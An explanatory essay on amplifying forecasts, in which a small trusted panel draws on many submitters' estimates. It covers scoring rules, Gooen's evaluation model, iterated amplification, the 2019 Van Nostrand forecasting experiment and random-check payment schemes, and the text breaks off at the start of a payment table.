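# Amplifying forecasts with a small trusted group that updates on many people's estimates

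## What it means to amplify a forecast

Amplifying a forecast means using estimates and arguments from many people or AI systems, called submitters, to extend what a small trusted group can do. The trusted group still gives the final answer. Submitters need no credentials, and nobody trusts them in advance. This forecasting method borrows from research on how people could supervise AI systems whose work is too large or too difficult to check in full.

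Suppose a panel of three judges must estimate the probability that a city's new tram line will carry paying passengers within twelve months, and two hundred people submit their own estimates. Each judge first writes down a prior, which is their probability before seeing any submissions. The priors are 60%, 65% and 70%, so the panel starts at 65%. All two hundred submissions give a number, and the numbers average 52%. Sixty also give reasons, most of which repeat a newspaper report about late tram deliveries that the judges had already read. But one submitter, who used to work for the rail regulator, points out that a new line needs a safety certificate, that the last few certificates took ten to fourteen months, and that the operator has not yet applied. The judges confirm this in the public register and revise to 15%, 20% and 25%. The panel's verdict, meaning its conclusion after studying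 the question, is 20%.

The case is invented, and tidier than a real one would be. The panel started above the crowd's average and ended well below it because one checkable fact outweighed everything else. No formula applied to the two hundred numbers would have made that revision. A less careful panel could easily have missed the fact or believed a false one.

### Scoring an estimate

A verdict of 20% means the tram could still open. If the panel is well calibrated, about one in five of the events it gives a 20% chance will happen. Comparing forecasters requires a score, and two are in common use.

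The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. Suppose twelve months pass and no tram runs. The verdict of 20% scores 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, while the panel's prior of 65% would have scored 0.42 and the crowd's average of 52% would have scored 0.27. An older form of the score adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" together, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double these figures. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) uses the older form, so its scores need to be halved before they are compared with the ones here.

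The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Zero is again perfect, and lower is worse. The panel gave "no tram" 80%, which scores −0.22 using the natural logarithm. Its prior was 35%, which scores −1.05. The scores depend on the base of the logarithm, so 70% on something that happened scores −0.36 in natural logarithms but −0.51 in base 2. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, a December 2019 report on an experiment with one trusted researcher, roughly translates −0.5 as 70% confidence, which fits base 2.

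The Brier and log scores differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If the panel had said 10% and the tram had opened, the Brier score would have been 0.81. At 1% it would have been 0.98, which is only a little worse, but the log score would have dropped from −2.3 to −4.6. A forecaster who says 0% to something that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that submitters get the best expected score by stating their real probability. A submitter who believes 70% and says 70% expects a Brier score of 0.21. Saying 90% to look decisive worsens the expected score to 0.25. Even with a proper scoring rule, a single result isn't informative, because luck averages out only over many questions. If the tram had opened, the panel's researched forecast of 20% would have scored 0.64, worse than the 0.12 its quick prior would have scored.

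### Judges who read, and submitters who predict the judges

In the tram case, the submitters estimate something about the world, and the judges read what they send and update. People also call it "amplification" when the submitters estimate what the judges will conclude.

Suppose a foundation has five hundred factual claims to check, and its judges need four hours for each. They don't have two thousand hours, so submitters predict, for each claim, the verdict the judges would reach if they studied it. The judges then study twenty-five claims chosen at random, which takes a hundred hours, and the foundation pays submitters according to how well they predicted those twenty-five verdicts. Because nobody knows in advance which claims this random check will cover, submitters have a reason to try on all of them. For the other 475 claims, the foundation uses an aggregate of the predictions, such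 as their average, in place of the judges' verdicts.

The judges who read submissions get a better answer to a question they will answer anyway, while the foundation gets answers to questions its judges will never look at. The foundation also gets a way to settle questions that events never settle. The tram panel doesn't need this, because people can wait and see whether a tram runs. But no future event will show whether the law in pre-industrial Britain favoured industry more than the law on the Continent did, which was one of the claims in the 2019 experiment. For a claim like that, a trusted person's considered verdict may be the best standard available. The drawback is that a submitter who knows the judges are wrong about something earns more by predicting their mistake than by correcting it.

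For the same reason, a good result in one arrangement is weak evidence about the other. A crowd that predicts the panel's verdicts closely understands the panel, but reading the crowd's submissions might not make the panel more accurate. And a panel that does improve by reading submissions may have improved because of three or four good arguments, so the average of the submitters' numbers could still be a poor substitute for the panel when it is absent.

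### Gooen's model of 2018

Ozzie Gooen's *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems* (2018) gives the general description of schemes like the foundation's. Gooen's example is a reviewer called Samantha, who scores research papers from 1 to 10. Her reviews are thorough and widely trusted, but there are far more papers than she can review. Other people therefore submit probability distributions over the score she would give. In the simplest version, they have a month to predict her scores for a hundred papers, and then she reviews ten chosen at random. After several rounds, outsiders can see how accurate the predictors are and how best to combine their predictions.

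The model consists of a judging process, the "measurables" it judges, and predictors who estimate what it would conclude about each one. A measurable might be the quality of a paper or the expected value of a project. Gooen argues that a measurable has a meaning only relative to a particular judging process, so the predictors estimate the quality of paper X according to Samantha's procedure, not its quality in general. He prefers an organisation to an individual as the judge, since any one person may well fail to deliver the promised reviews over several years.

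Ordinary forecasting contests also fit the model, but their judging process is simple. Somebody looks up last year's GDP, for example. Gooen suggests that the process could be slow and expensive, because it no longer has to run often. A reviewer who now spends four hours on a paper might spend forty on each paper picked by lottery. With the numbers in his example, this takes no extra time, since a hundred papers at four hours each and ten papers at forty hours each both take four hundred hours.

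Gooen separates two benefits. "Scaling" means getting more verdicts, or at least more estimates of verdicts, and getting them sooner. "Amplification", in his narrower sense, means improving or speeding up the judging process, for example by having Samantha read the summaries and arguments that predictors have written. He expected scaling to matter much more, especially early on. He also saw a danger in amplification, because predictors who learn which arguments Samantha likes could lead her away from accurate judgments.

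When judges do read the predictors' evidence, as in the 2019 experiment, the two arrangements merge. According to *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, the judge first received the submitters' sources and facts without their opinions and probabilities, which she saw only after reaching her own verdict. This precaution is sensible, but it cannot remove the circularity, because submitters who supply evidence help produce the verdict they are paid for predicting.

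Gooen later considered how much new research such a judge should do in *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel*. Suppose well-calibrated submitters give a claim a 60% probability, and the judge starts from all of their evidence. Ten more hours of research will change her estimate, but the submitters can't predict the direction, because if they could, they would already have changed their own estimates. She might end at 90% or 30% with equal probability, which still averages 60%. The research makes the submitters' payments riskier without changing what they should predict, so Gooen suggests that the judge may only need to confirm that the predictions were reasonably calibrated. He acknowledges that nobody can assume they were.

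The argument seems right about the submitters but incomplete about the answer. A judge who ends at 90% or 30%, and is calibrated at both, has an expected Brier score of 0.15, compared with 0.24 for a forecast of 60% every time. But she improves only the forecasts for claims she studies. If she studies twenty-five out of five hundred, that is one claim in twenty, and an organiser short of judges' time might reasonably do without the improvement.

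### Where the idea came from

Gooen compared his model to a proposal for training AI, and the 2019 experimenters took the word "amplification" from it. The proposal, described in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), is meant for tasks that are too hard for a person either to do or to grade. In this method, called iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of an AI model, and combines the replies. The model then learns to predict the combined answer. This makes it a somewhat better assistant, so the person working with the copies can answer somewhat harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The tests used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a fixed program in place of the person. The model learned nearly as fast as one trained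 on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of worked examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. Christiano and his co-authors say that these tests don't show whether people can split up messy real questions.

An earlier proposal by Christiano is closer to the foundation's scheme. In *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality* (2016), he described a forum with one trusted moderator who rates only a few comments. A machine-learning model learns to predict the moderator's ratings, mainly from ordinary users' votes, and its predictions decide what readers see. The votes matter only insofar as they help predict those ratings. *Venire* (2024) describes a working tool for Reddit that uses similar predictions to direct moderators' attention, while people still make the rulings. Its model learns from moderation logs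 how each member of a moderating team would rule on a case, and cases on which they would probably disagree go to a panel vote.

Other work also relies on the difference between a few careful judgments and many that take less effort. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project that Gooen cites, tried to have machine-learning systems predict the conclusions people reach after research, for example on whether a politician's statement is true. In the testing of AI models, *AutoEval Done Right* combines a small set of human labels with a large set of machine-made ones and uses the human labels to correct the bias in the machine-made ones. The foundation could make a similar correction. If the submitters' predictions averaged ten points higher than the verdicts on the twenty-five randomly chosen claims, it could lower its estimate of the average for all five hundred, although it still would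 not know which individual claims the submitters had got wrong.

### Averages, markets, Delphi panels and employees

The simplest alternative is to average the submissions without using judges. Combining several forecasts often beats relying on one, as Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) note, and the usual explanation is that individual errors point in different directions and cancel. Averaging does not remove errors that people share. Suppose all two hundred tram submitters start from a ministry announcement that makes an opening look 20 points more likely than it is, and each then adds a personal error. The average removes most of the personal errors but keeps the 20-point error, and adding more submitters who rely on the announcement, even two thousand, would not change that. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) calls this shared information bias and offers a statistical correction. Judges who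 read the reasons can also correct for it by noticing that 150 submissions rest on the same announcement and counting it once, though they may miss the overlap or wrongly reject a good average.

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, one dollar if an event happens. A price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of about 30%. Traders can profit from what they know without telling anyone, and no one has the authority to overrule the price. The tram panel, by contrast, depends on people sharing what they know. The former regulator's information was useful because it came with a reason that the judges could look up.

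Atanasov and colleagues used data from a US government forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 to compare prediction markets with polls, in which forecasters state probabilities and a formula combines them. The two methods were statistically tied. Small crowds made up of the top 2% of forecasters did better than crowds three times as large, and that difference was much bigger than any between markets and polls. These elite forecasters made their own forecasts and did not revise them after reading a larger crowd's submissions, so the result supports choosing judges by their record but leaves open whether the crowd would have helped them.

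A Delphi panel resembles the tram panel more closely than a market does. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes a hand-picked group of anonymous experts who answer the same questions several times and see one another's answers between rounds. In Lancaster University's definition, averaging determines the panel's position after two or three rounds. Everyone on a Delphi panel is trusted from the start, and everyone's final number enters the result. Amplification also takes estimates from people nobody has vetted, though in the tram case those estimates have no direct weight in the result. The methods can also be nested. For example, three judges who have read two hundred submissions could settle their differences through Delphi rounds.

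A reader who commented on the 2019 experiment compared it to hiring people. A researcher with a hundred questions could employ ten assistants, give them ten questions each, and pay them according to how well she thinks they did. Having employees is "amplification" in that sense too. The commenter thought the forecasting version had significant disadvantages, because it cannot reward a clear explanation or pay an assistant who thinks the boss is biased for saying so. One reply was that submitters who can see the current aggregate may learn from it and compete to improve on it. Another commenter proposed that a scheme should count as amplification if it delivers the same quality for less money and time, or better quality for the same money and time, and continues to do so as the number of questions grows.

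## The 2019 experiment, from start to finish

Elizabeth Van Nostrand is an independent researcher known for her "epistemic spot checks", in which she investigates a few claims from a non-fiction book to decide whether to trust it. In *What comes after epistemic spot checks* (2019), she reports that thoroughly checking a single paragraph of a published paper took her ten to twenty hours. That year she joined a project on Foretold, an online prediction platform that Gooen helped to develop, to see whether other people could predict her conclusions well enough to replace some of the checking. The submitters were predicting a judge's verdicts, so the experiment mainly tests the foundation's arrangement.

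The project began with two small trials on books about the fall of Rome. Both went badly, partly because of how the questions were worded. One question was whether the burden of disease in Roman cities was "very high". Van Nostrand expected to settle it in two minutes, but she could not say what separated "high" from "very high" and ended with a range of 60% to 90%. On a claim about the size of Roman ships, she and three submitters all searched the web and found what looked like confirmation. At the last moment she thought to check Chinese ships and discovered that all four of them were wrong.

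In *Epistemic spot checks the fall of Rome* (2019), her account of the second trial, Van Nostrand wrote that the predictions had not been very accurate so far, and that whether they helped depended on how one weighted the questions. Such a scheme is meant to predict her verdict on claims she never checks, but some of the answers for those claims were too vague to use. For example, the submitters' predicted verdict on the claim that hardly any new coins reached Britain after the start of the fifth century ranged from 32% to 94%.

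### Predicting a curve

The main round opened on 16 October 2019, with prizes of up to $65 a question. Van Nostrand chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, David Landes's history of the industrial revolution, and added a question about the book's overall reliability. Some claims were broad, like the one about British and Continental law. Others were numerical, such as the average French wage before the industrial revolution as a percentage of the British wage. She rated each claim from 1 to 10 for its importance to the book's argument, then spent three minutes on each prior.

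For a typical claim, her prior was a curve over the range from 0% to 100%, showing where she expected her probability to settle if she spent ten more hours on the question. A curve concentrated between 60% and 80% would mean that she leaned towards believing the claim and didn't expect more reading to change that much. Her verdicts took the same form, so submitters had to predict how sure she would be as well as which way she would lean. Someone who knew for certain that a claim was true could still do badly by expecting her to be equally certain.

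Nineteen people took part, recruited from a forecasting mailing list. The organisers had built the list from other forecasting platforms and from events connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Some participants were very able forecasters and others had much less experience. They predicted what Van Nostrand would conclude about each claim after spending about 45 minutes on it, and they could add comments with their sources and reasoning. Each received a base payment and a bonus for beating the group's aggregate. The bonus gave them a reason to keep good evidence to themselves, though several wrote detailed comments anyway. The experimenters had hoped to learn whether participants would work harder on the important claims, but found that people mostly chose the questions that interested them.

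Submitters could see earlier predictions and the current aggregate. Van Nostrand had entered her priors on the platform as predictions, so the first submitters could probably see them. People found it so natural to copy the aggregate and edit it slightly that Foretold's developers added a shortcut for it.

### Eight verdicts in six hours

Van Nostrand used a random number generator to pick eight of the ten claims, and divided six hours among them as she saw fit. For each claim, she began with a briefing that included the submitters' evidence but not their opinions or numbers. *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* includes an example of the editing. One submitter thought the claim about British law was more likely true than not, because the English Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had reduced the power of the monarch and gentry and increased that of merchants. The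 briefing kept the two events and their effects but left out the conclusion. The remaining sentence still strongly suggests that conclusion, so the editing probably hid the submitters' numbers better than it hid their opinions.

She informally estimated that the submitters' research saved her between zero and one hour per claim. After reaching her verdicts, she read all the comments and predictions in full and was allowed to change her verdicts, but she didn't change any of them. Only this part of the experiment resembles the tram panel, and it is a weak test because she had already absorbed the submitters' evidence, had only their opinions left to learn, and had just committed herself to an answer.

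The experimenters also checked whether her verdicts were stable. She drew two of the eight claims at random and spent three more hours on each. For the other six, she waited a week, reread her notes and entered new verdicts. The experimenters concluded that she was highly consistent and reliable.

Van Nostrand's account in *Epistemic Spot Check* (2019) weakens that conclusion. By bad luck, she drew the two claims that had the least to gain from extra time. Both were strict factual questions with a limited amount of material to read. She had stopped work on several other claims after an hour while still very uncertain, because reducing the uncertainty would have taken far longer. Those claims presumably got only the rereading, which can show whether she gets the same numbers from the same notes but not whether better notes would have changed her numbers.

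### The scores

The experimenters averaged the submitters' final predictions on each claim and scored the average with a version of the log score. The mailing-list group averaged about −0.5, while Van Nostrand's priors averaged about −4. A second group, made up of crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay), also scored about −4. The experimenters recruited them through the platform Positly after the original round ended. They earned about $15 an hour, with a $35 bonus for the top three.

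The experimenters compare a score of −4 to giving about 5% to something that happens, and a score of −0.5 to giving it 70%. Both comparisons fit only if the scores are logarithms to base 2. In natural logarithms, the scores correspond to 2% and 61%. But in the comments on *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, one of the experimenters wrote the scoring rule with a natural logarithm. If the published averages are natural logarithms, the mailing-list group did somewhat worse than the equivalent of 70%, and the priors did much worse than the equivalent of 5%. The gap between them is large in either case. The experimenters warn that a comparison with yes-or-no forecasts is only a rough guide when people are predicting curves.

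The mailing-list group beat the crowdworkers on every claim, which is unlikely to be luck, but the experimenters' 95% confidence intervals for the two groups' scores overlapped for roughly 80% to 90% of the round. Nobody had told the crowdworkers that Van Nostrand had written the claims and would judge them, which was a serious handicap because the task was to predict her judgments. They also put in less effort and did not use Foretold's tools for combining several curves, which can protect a forecaster from very bad scores. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the mailing-list group's lead came from forecasting skill, knowledge of the judge, or time spent.

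Most of the mailing-list group's improvement came from the first two predictions on each claim. The experimenters measured each prediction by the share of the remaining distance to zero that it closed, so a move from −4 to −2 counted the same as a later move from −1 to −0.5. Later predictions added little even on this scale, which gives them more credit for small gains. One possible reason is that the first person to answer most questions was also one of the best participants. Later submitters may also have stayed close to the aggregate they could see. More important for judging the result, the experimenters also suggest that the prior may have been too narrow, and that averaging two or three curves may have been enough to widen it.

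### What the submitters' information cost

The experimenters also asked whether the submitters were worth their cost. They took the information that submitters supplied, as a percentage of what Van Nostrand supplied, and divided it by the submitters' cost as a percentage of hers. If this benefit/cost ratio is above 1, a dollar spent on submitters buys more information than a dollar spent on her.

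To measure information, the experimenters took the mean of her final curve as the true answer. They then scored her prior, the submitters' aggregate and her verdict by the probability that each gave to that answer, and weighted the claims by importance. The benefit is the submitters' improvement on the prior divided by her own improvement on it:

benefit = (aggregate's score − prior's score) / (verdict's score − prior's score)

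The experimenters surveyed participants about the value of their time and estimated that an aggregate prediction from the mailing-list group cost 1.2 times as much as asking Van Nostrand. They report the group's information per unit of cost as both 0.72 and 0.73 times hers. Multiplying by 1.2 shows that the group supplied roughly 87% as much information as she did.

The average log scores give nearly the same result. If her verdict is scored as a perfect zero, her research improved on the prior by 4 points and the submitters improved on it by 3.5, or 87.5% as much. Dividing that by 1.2 gives 0.73. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the experimenters' calculation used a different measure. The crowdworkers' ratio was negative because their aggregate gave her final answer less probability than her three-minute prior had.

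One commenter objected that the measure rewards putting probability at the centre of Van Nostrand's curve, although the submitters' task was to predict the whole curve. A submitter who put all their probability on that point would therefore beat one who had predicted her curve exactly. Gooen replied that the distinction had confused people and that he was unsure how best to handle it, but he defended the calculation, arguing that her first curve was itself only an estimate of a correct value.

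The cost estimate is shakier, because it leaves out the time the organisers spent designing and running the experiment and depends heavily on how each person's time is priced. The experimenters estimated from the survey that a submitter spent about 30 minutes on a claim on average, and usually between 10 and 70. If all nineteen submitters had answered every claim, they would have spent a total of nine and a half hours on each, compared with about 45 minutes for Van Nostrand. For the cost to be 120%, an hour of their time would then have to be worth about a tenth as much as an hour of hers, or a little over a third as much if only five people answered a typical claim.

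Taken on its own, a ratio of 0.73 means the foundation should buy more of Van Nostrand's hours for as long as she has any to sell. The experimenters answer that submitters can work in parallel on far more questions than she could reach. They add that submitters who supplied a tenth of her value at a hundredth of her cost would be a good purchase. Gooen did not think the ratio was very important, because Van Nostrand's time was cheap compared with other judges he might want to use. If a judge cost five times as much and the submitters did equally well, the cost would fall to 24% of the judge's and the ratio would rise to 3.6. But a judge often costs more because she knows things most people don't, which would also make her harder to predict.

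Using fewer submitters might also help. If two of the nineteen had supplied 60% as much information as Van Nostrand, at two-nineteenths of the group's cost, the ratio would have been nearly 5. But an organiser would need to know in advance which two to ask. And if those two helped mainly by widening an overconfident prior, Van Nostrand could have widened it herself at no cost.

### How much came from widening the prior

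A log score penalises confident mistakes severely, and a narrow curve drawn after three minutes' thought can easily be one. To see how much this could matter, consider an invented example in which Van Nostrand's verdict on a claim is a bell curve centred on 62%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, so that about two-thirds of it lies between 57% and 67%. Her prior was just as narrow but centred on 50%. Relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, extends the log score to curves, so that a prediction identical to the verdict scores zero. In base 2, the prior scores −4.2.

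A flat curve, which treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely, scores −2.3, better than the prior in this example. Keeping the centre at 50% and widening the standard deviation to 13 points raises the score to −1.4. Without any new knowledge about the industrial revolution, that change achieves three-quarters of the improvement from −4.2 to −0.5.

The benefit calculation has the same weakness. In the example, the widened prior gives much more probability to 62% than the narrow one did, and the experimenters' formula would credit it with about half the information that the judge's research supplied.

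The example uses the best possible width for a miss of 12 points, which Van Nostrand could not have known beforehand, and her real curves may have looked different. Still, the experimenters noted afterwards that averaging the predictions with a flat curve would have improved them. That fits the suspicion that people were drawing their curves too narrow, and also the fact that most of the improvement came from the first two predictions.

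The crowdworkers' results suggest that added uncertainty doesn't fully explain the mailing-list group's improvement. The experimenters think averaging the crowdworkers' predictions probably added some uncertainty too, but the average scored only slightly better than the prior. And if widening the curve produces about half of the possible improvement, as in the example, something else must account for the rest of the mailing-list group's 87%. The group probably did know something about where Van Nostrand would end up, but the change from −4 to −0.5 exaggerates how much. A better test would compare the submitters with her prior mixed with a flat curve, in a proportion fixed in advance. The experimenters published their data, but neither of their reports includes that comparison.

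### One judge and one good round

The experimenters describe the project as an exploration rather than a rigorous experiment, and say that the sample was small and no single result was highly robust. They still wrote that the mailing-list group had predicted Van Nostrand very successfully, and tentatively took the result as proof that this kind of amplification is possible. They showed only that, on eight claims from one book, interested people who knew who the judge was predicted her conclusions much better than her own quick guesses did.

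The experiment did not show that the scheme works at scale. Van Nostrand checked eight claims out of ten, so nobody learned how hard people would work on a claim with a one-in-twenty chance of being checked. The experimenters acknowledge that adding claims without adding checks would require proportionally larger rewards, but their cost estimate doesn't include this increase.

Some of the submitters' accuracy may also be circular, because Van Nostrand saw their evidence. If she relied on a mistaken article about French wages that a submitter cited, a prediction based on the same article would look accurate. The experimenters recognised this risk and were considering using questions with known answers and a judge who would not see the comments in a later round. A commenter added that the mailing-list group and Van Nostrand might have shared some biases, which would also have raised the group's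 scores.

Counting the two Rome trials, the project had one success in three attempts. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* says in a footnote that the aggregates in both trials were poor at predicting Van Nostrand, and that the trials involved about a tenth of the main round's forecasting effort. Van Nostrand also had twice as much time for the main round as for the second trial. These are good reasons to expect better results, so the improvement may well be real. But with so many changes at once, nobody can say which mattered, and an organiser running a similar contest with a small group should not count on a result like the main round's.

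A replication would help settle this. Later posts that link to the two 2019 reports include announcements of forecasting prizes, a talk by Gooen and, in May 2023, a proposal for a new way of estimating value. None has a title that suggests a replication, though someone may have repeated the experiment without linking to the reports.

### Why not just hire researchers?

The commenter who compared the scheme to employing ten assistants argued that judging research is usually much easier than doing it, because anyone who does research already has to judge a great deal of earlier work. An employer can therefore read her assistants' work and pay them what it seems to be worth, even on questions she never investigates herself. If reading everything would take too long, she can read a random sample. She can also ask her assistants for probabilities. A forecasting contest instead scores submitters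 only on whether their predictions matched the judge's own research. The commenter thought this restriction would mainly suit someone who did not trust herself to grade research fairly.

The commenter also doubted that submitters with inside knowledge would be paid for it. Unlike a trader in a prediction market, a submitter is trying to predict what a judge will conclude, so a private fact is profitable only if the judge finds it too. The judge will miss a fact that is too well hidden, and all the other submitters will also have any fact that is easy to find. The scheme therefore works best for facts that a few submitters already know and that a judge would come across in a few hours of research.

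Gooen agreed that questions have to fall in roughly this range: hard enough for outside forecasts to be useful, but open enough for outsiders to have a chance. The 2019 design widened the range somewhat, because submitters could put a hidden fact in a comment that Van Nostrand would see. But submitters also influenced the verdicts through these comments.

Gooen conceded much of the rest, including that having employees could count as amplification, that hiring is more flexible, and that online forecasting would probably be relatively expensive in the short term. His case for a standard process rested on what it might become. If everyone answers in the same numerical form, an organiser can keep statistics on each person's accuracy and calibration, and use them to improve the system in ways that would be difficult with written reports. The experimenters similarly point out that a program can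 average a hundred predictions at once, but somebody has to read twenty documents one at a time. Another reply defended the scheme as a game in which young researchers could build skills and a reputation, which seemed much harder to arrange through ordinary employment.

Another reader learned that some submitters had spent longer on a claim than Van Nostrand had, and wondered whether the scheme would scale. If the submitters are generalist researchers, a foundation with more questions will need more researchers either way. The reply was that the organisers had selected submitters only loosely, for some forecasting experience, and that several were much less experienced than others. This partly answers the concern, but the crowdworkers, whom the organisers had not selected for forecasting experience, were of no use. The supply of suitable people may therefore still be a serious limit.

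The experiment doesn't show which of the two arrangements is better, because nobody hired assistants for comparison. By its figures, a second researcher as good as Van Nostrand and no more expensive would have been the better purchase, providing all of the information at 100% of the cost instead of 87% of the information at 120% of the cost. The figures don't show how to find such a person. A fair test would spend the same amount on a few paid assistants as on a forecasting contest, give both groups the same claims and deadline, and then have a judge who hadn't seen either group's work research the claims.

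Such a test would also have to consider which questions each arrangement gets right. The experimenters give the extreme example of a venture capitalist who asks a crowd to predict which startups she will fund. The crowd always predicts that she will decline, and it is right 99 times out of 100. But the hundredth company, which she never looks at, would have earned more than all her other investments combined. An assistant who had noticed that company could have argued for it, and she could have paid a large bonus for that advice.

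## Getting honest estimates through random checks and payments

Van Nostrand checked eight claims out of ten, so the people predicting her verdicts could expect a score on most of their work. A scheme that saves much of a judge's time has to check a far smaller share. Submitters then need a reason to work on claims the judges will probably never check.

Submitters have a reason to answer honestly if they can't tell which claims the lottery will pick. Suppose the judges will check ten claims out of a hundred. Each claim has a one in ten chance of being checked, whatever the submitter says about it, so every possible answer has a tenth of the expected reward it would have if the judges checked everything. The answer with the highest expected reward is therefore the same. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 ways of rewarding honest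 answers, notes that multiplying a proper scoring rule by a constant leaves it proper. Here, the constant is the probability of a check.

Paying submitters based on random checks keeps them honest, but it doesn't ensure that they research their estimates. Half an hour of research takes the same effort whether or not the judges check the claim. If that research raises a submitter's expected reward by $8 when the claim is certain to be checked, it raises it by only 80 cents when the chance of a check is one in ten. To restore the $8, the organiser has to multiply the rewards on checked claims by ten.

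### A hundred claims and ten checks

A submitter who answers all hundred claims and earns an average of $20 per scored answer would expect $2,000 if the judges scored everything. If the judges check only ten claims but pay ten times as much for each, she expects $200 from each of the ten, which still totals $2,000. The judges' total time also stays the same if they spend 40 hours on each checked claim instead of 4 hours on every claim, as in Gooen's example.

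On the ninety unchecked claims, though, the organiser gets a prediction of the judge's verdict after forty hours' work instead of her actual verdict after four. This is better only if the prediction is closer to the forty-hour verdict than the four-hour verdict would have been. The organiser can test this on the ten checked claims by having the judge write down her view after four hours and then carry on. The comparison slightly favours her early view, since she may be reluctant to abandon it.

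Tenfold rewards also make earnings depend more on luck. Suppose each scored answer is equally likely to earn nothing or $40 when the judges score everything. The standard deviation of the submitter's total is then $200, compared with about $630 with ten checks and tenfold rewards. Someone who answers only five claims has a 58% chance that the judges check none of them. As Lehmann notes, a proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only from people who care about their average reward and are indifferent to risk. Others have a reason to move their answers towards 50%, where the reward varies less. An organiser can reduce the problem by having each person answer many claims and paying part of the money as a fixed fee.

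The check can also come long after the estimates. In 2018 the economist Robin Hanson proposed a lottery that would give every scientific paper a small chance of a thorough evaluation some thirty years later. Historians would rank each chosen paper against its contemporaries by how important its topic was, how true and novel its claims were, and how influential it would have been if people had paid it more attention. In the meantime, traders could bet on any paper's eventual rank, with the bets counting only if the lottery picked that paper. Hanson argues that traders wouldn't have to wait thirty years for their money, because they could sell their bets, much as people now trade thirty-year bonds. An ordinary forecast can't be resold, so a foundation that paid forecasters only after thirty years would probably struggle to recruit them.

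### Random checks or chosen ones

With a lottery, judges spend some of their time on claims that are trivial or that everyone has clearly got right. Gooen considered letting the judges challenge the predictions that look most doubtful instead. This should find more errors per hour, but it also gives submitters a reason to concentrate on the claims they expect the judges to pick. Submitters' own answers may also affect whether they get a score. Someone who wants a score can attract a check by saying something odd, while someone who hasn't done the work can avoid one by staying close to everyone else's answers.

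The organiser also can't generalise from checks that aren't random. If the judges check the ten most suspicious-looking of a hundred claims and find six bad predictions, they learn very little about the other ninety. If they check ten claims at random and find that two predictions are badly wrong, a fifth of the other ninety may well be wrong too, though ten claims are too few for a precise estimate.

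Gooen also suggested weighting the lottery by importance. Suppose ten of the hundred claims matter a great deal. The organiser could give each of these a 46% chance of a check and each of the other ninety a 6% chance, which still comes to ten checks on average. If every checked answer earns the same reward, work on an important claim pays nearly eight times as much on average. That would give people a reason to choose important questions over interesting ones, which the 2019 participants mostly didn't do. Submitters would still do best by answering honestly, because their answers don't affect the chance of a check.

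Judges who run a lottery can still challenge anything else that looks wrong, as long as the organiser pays only for claims the lottery picked. Using both methods seems better than using either alone, although the extra challenges take time.

### Spot checks in peer grading

Teachers of large classes have a similar problem. Students can grade one another's essays, but the teaching assistants have time to grade only a few. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) compares two ways of getting students to grade carefully. In both, an assistant grades a random share of the essays, and students earn points for agreeing with the assistant. For the remaining essays, one method gives every student a fixed number of points. The other uses peer prediction formulas, which give students points for agreeing with one another. These formulas reward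 honest grading as long as everyone else is honest too.

Gao and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, constant pay never needs more checks than the second method, even though the second method also uses information from classmates. Their proof covers all the general-purpose peer-prediction formulas they knew of. Constant pay also gives a stronger guarantee, because each student does best by grading carefully whatever the other students do.

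Suppose students grade essays, and an assistant checks some of them at random. A student would give up 1 point to avoid the effort of reading an essay carefully. When the assistant checks an essay, a student who read it carefully expects 8 points, and one who only glanced at its length and spelling expects 3. If students receive a fixed number of points for unchecked essays, careful reading gains them 5 points when there is a check and nothing otherwise, so it makes up for the effort once the chance of a check reaches one in five.

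Now suppose that students earn points on unchecked essays by agreeing with their classmates, and that everyone else is grading by length and spelling. A student who does the same agrees with everybody and gets 4 points for an unchecked essay, while a student who reads carefully disagrees more often and gets 2. Careful reading is now worthwhile only if the chance of a check is at least three in seven, or about 43%, because the checks have to make up for both the effort and the points lost by disagreeing with the class.

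This problem arises whenever people have something easy to coordinate on, such as essay length for students, or the current aggregate and yesterday's headlines for forecasters. In a 2014 experiment that Lehmann describes, crowdworkers played a simple peer-prediction game for many rounds and soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better than true ones. People on flat pay reported more truthfully. However, telling the truth took no effort in that game, so the comparison favours flat pay.

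The theoretical result carries over only partly to the foundation. Gao and colleagues assume that rewards cost the teacher nothing, which is reasonable for points but not for money. They also assume that the assistants' grades are unbiased, if noisy. Checks reward careful work only to the extent that it predicts the verdict better than a glance does. If judges nearly always reject claims from a certain author, submitters will learn to judge by the byline. Still, Gao and colleagues report that a grading system using spot checks and constant pay worked well in a large class over three years.

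### Paying for improvement

Scoring each answer against the verdict doesn't measure what the answer added, because twenty people who copy a good estimate all get good scores. An organiser can avoid paying for copies by showing each submitter the current estimate and paying only for the improvement they make to it.

Let q be the estimate before the submitter's change and p the estimate after it. Under the log score, the payment is the new estimate's score minus the old one's:

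- ln p − ln q = ln(p/q) if the verdict is yes
- ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − q) = ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if the verdict is no

Moving the estimate from 50% to 80% therefore pays ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 if the verdict is yes and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 if it is no. If one unit is worth $100, the submitter gains $47 or loses $92. A submitter who believes the probability is 80% has these options.

| New estimate | Payment if yes | Payment if no | Expected payment |
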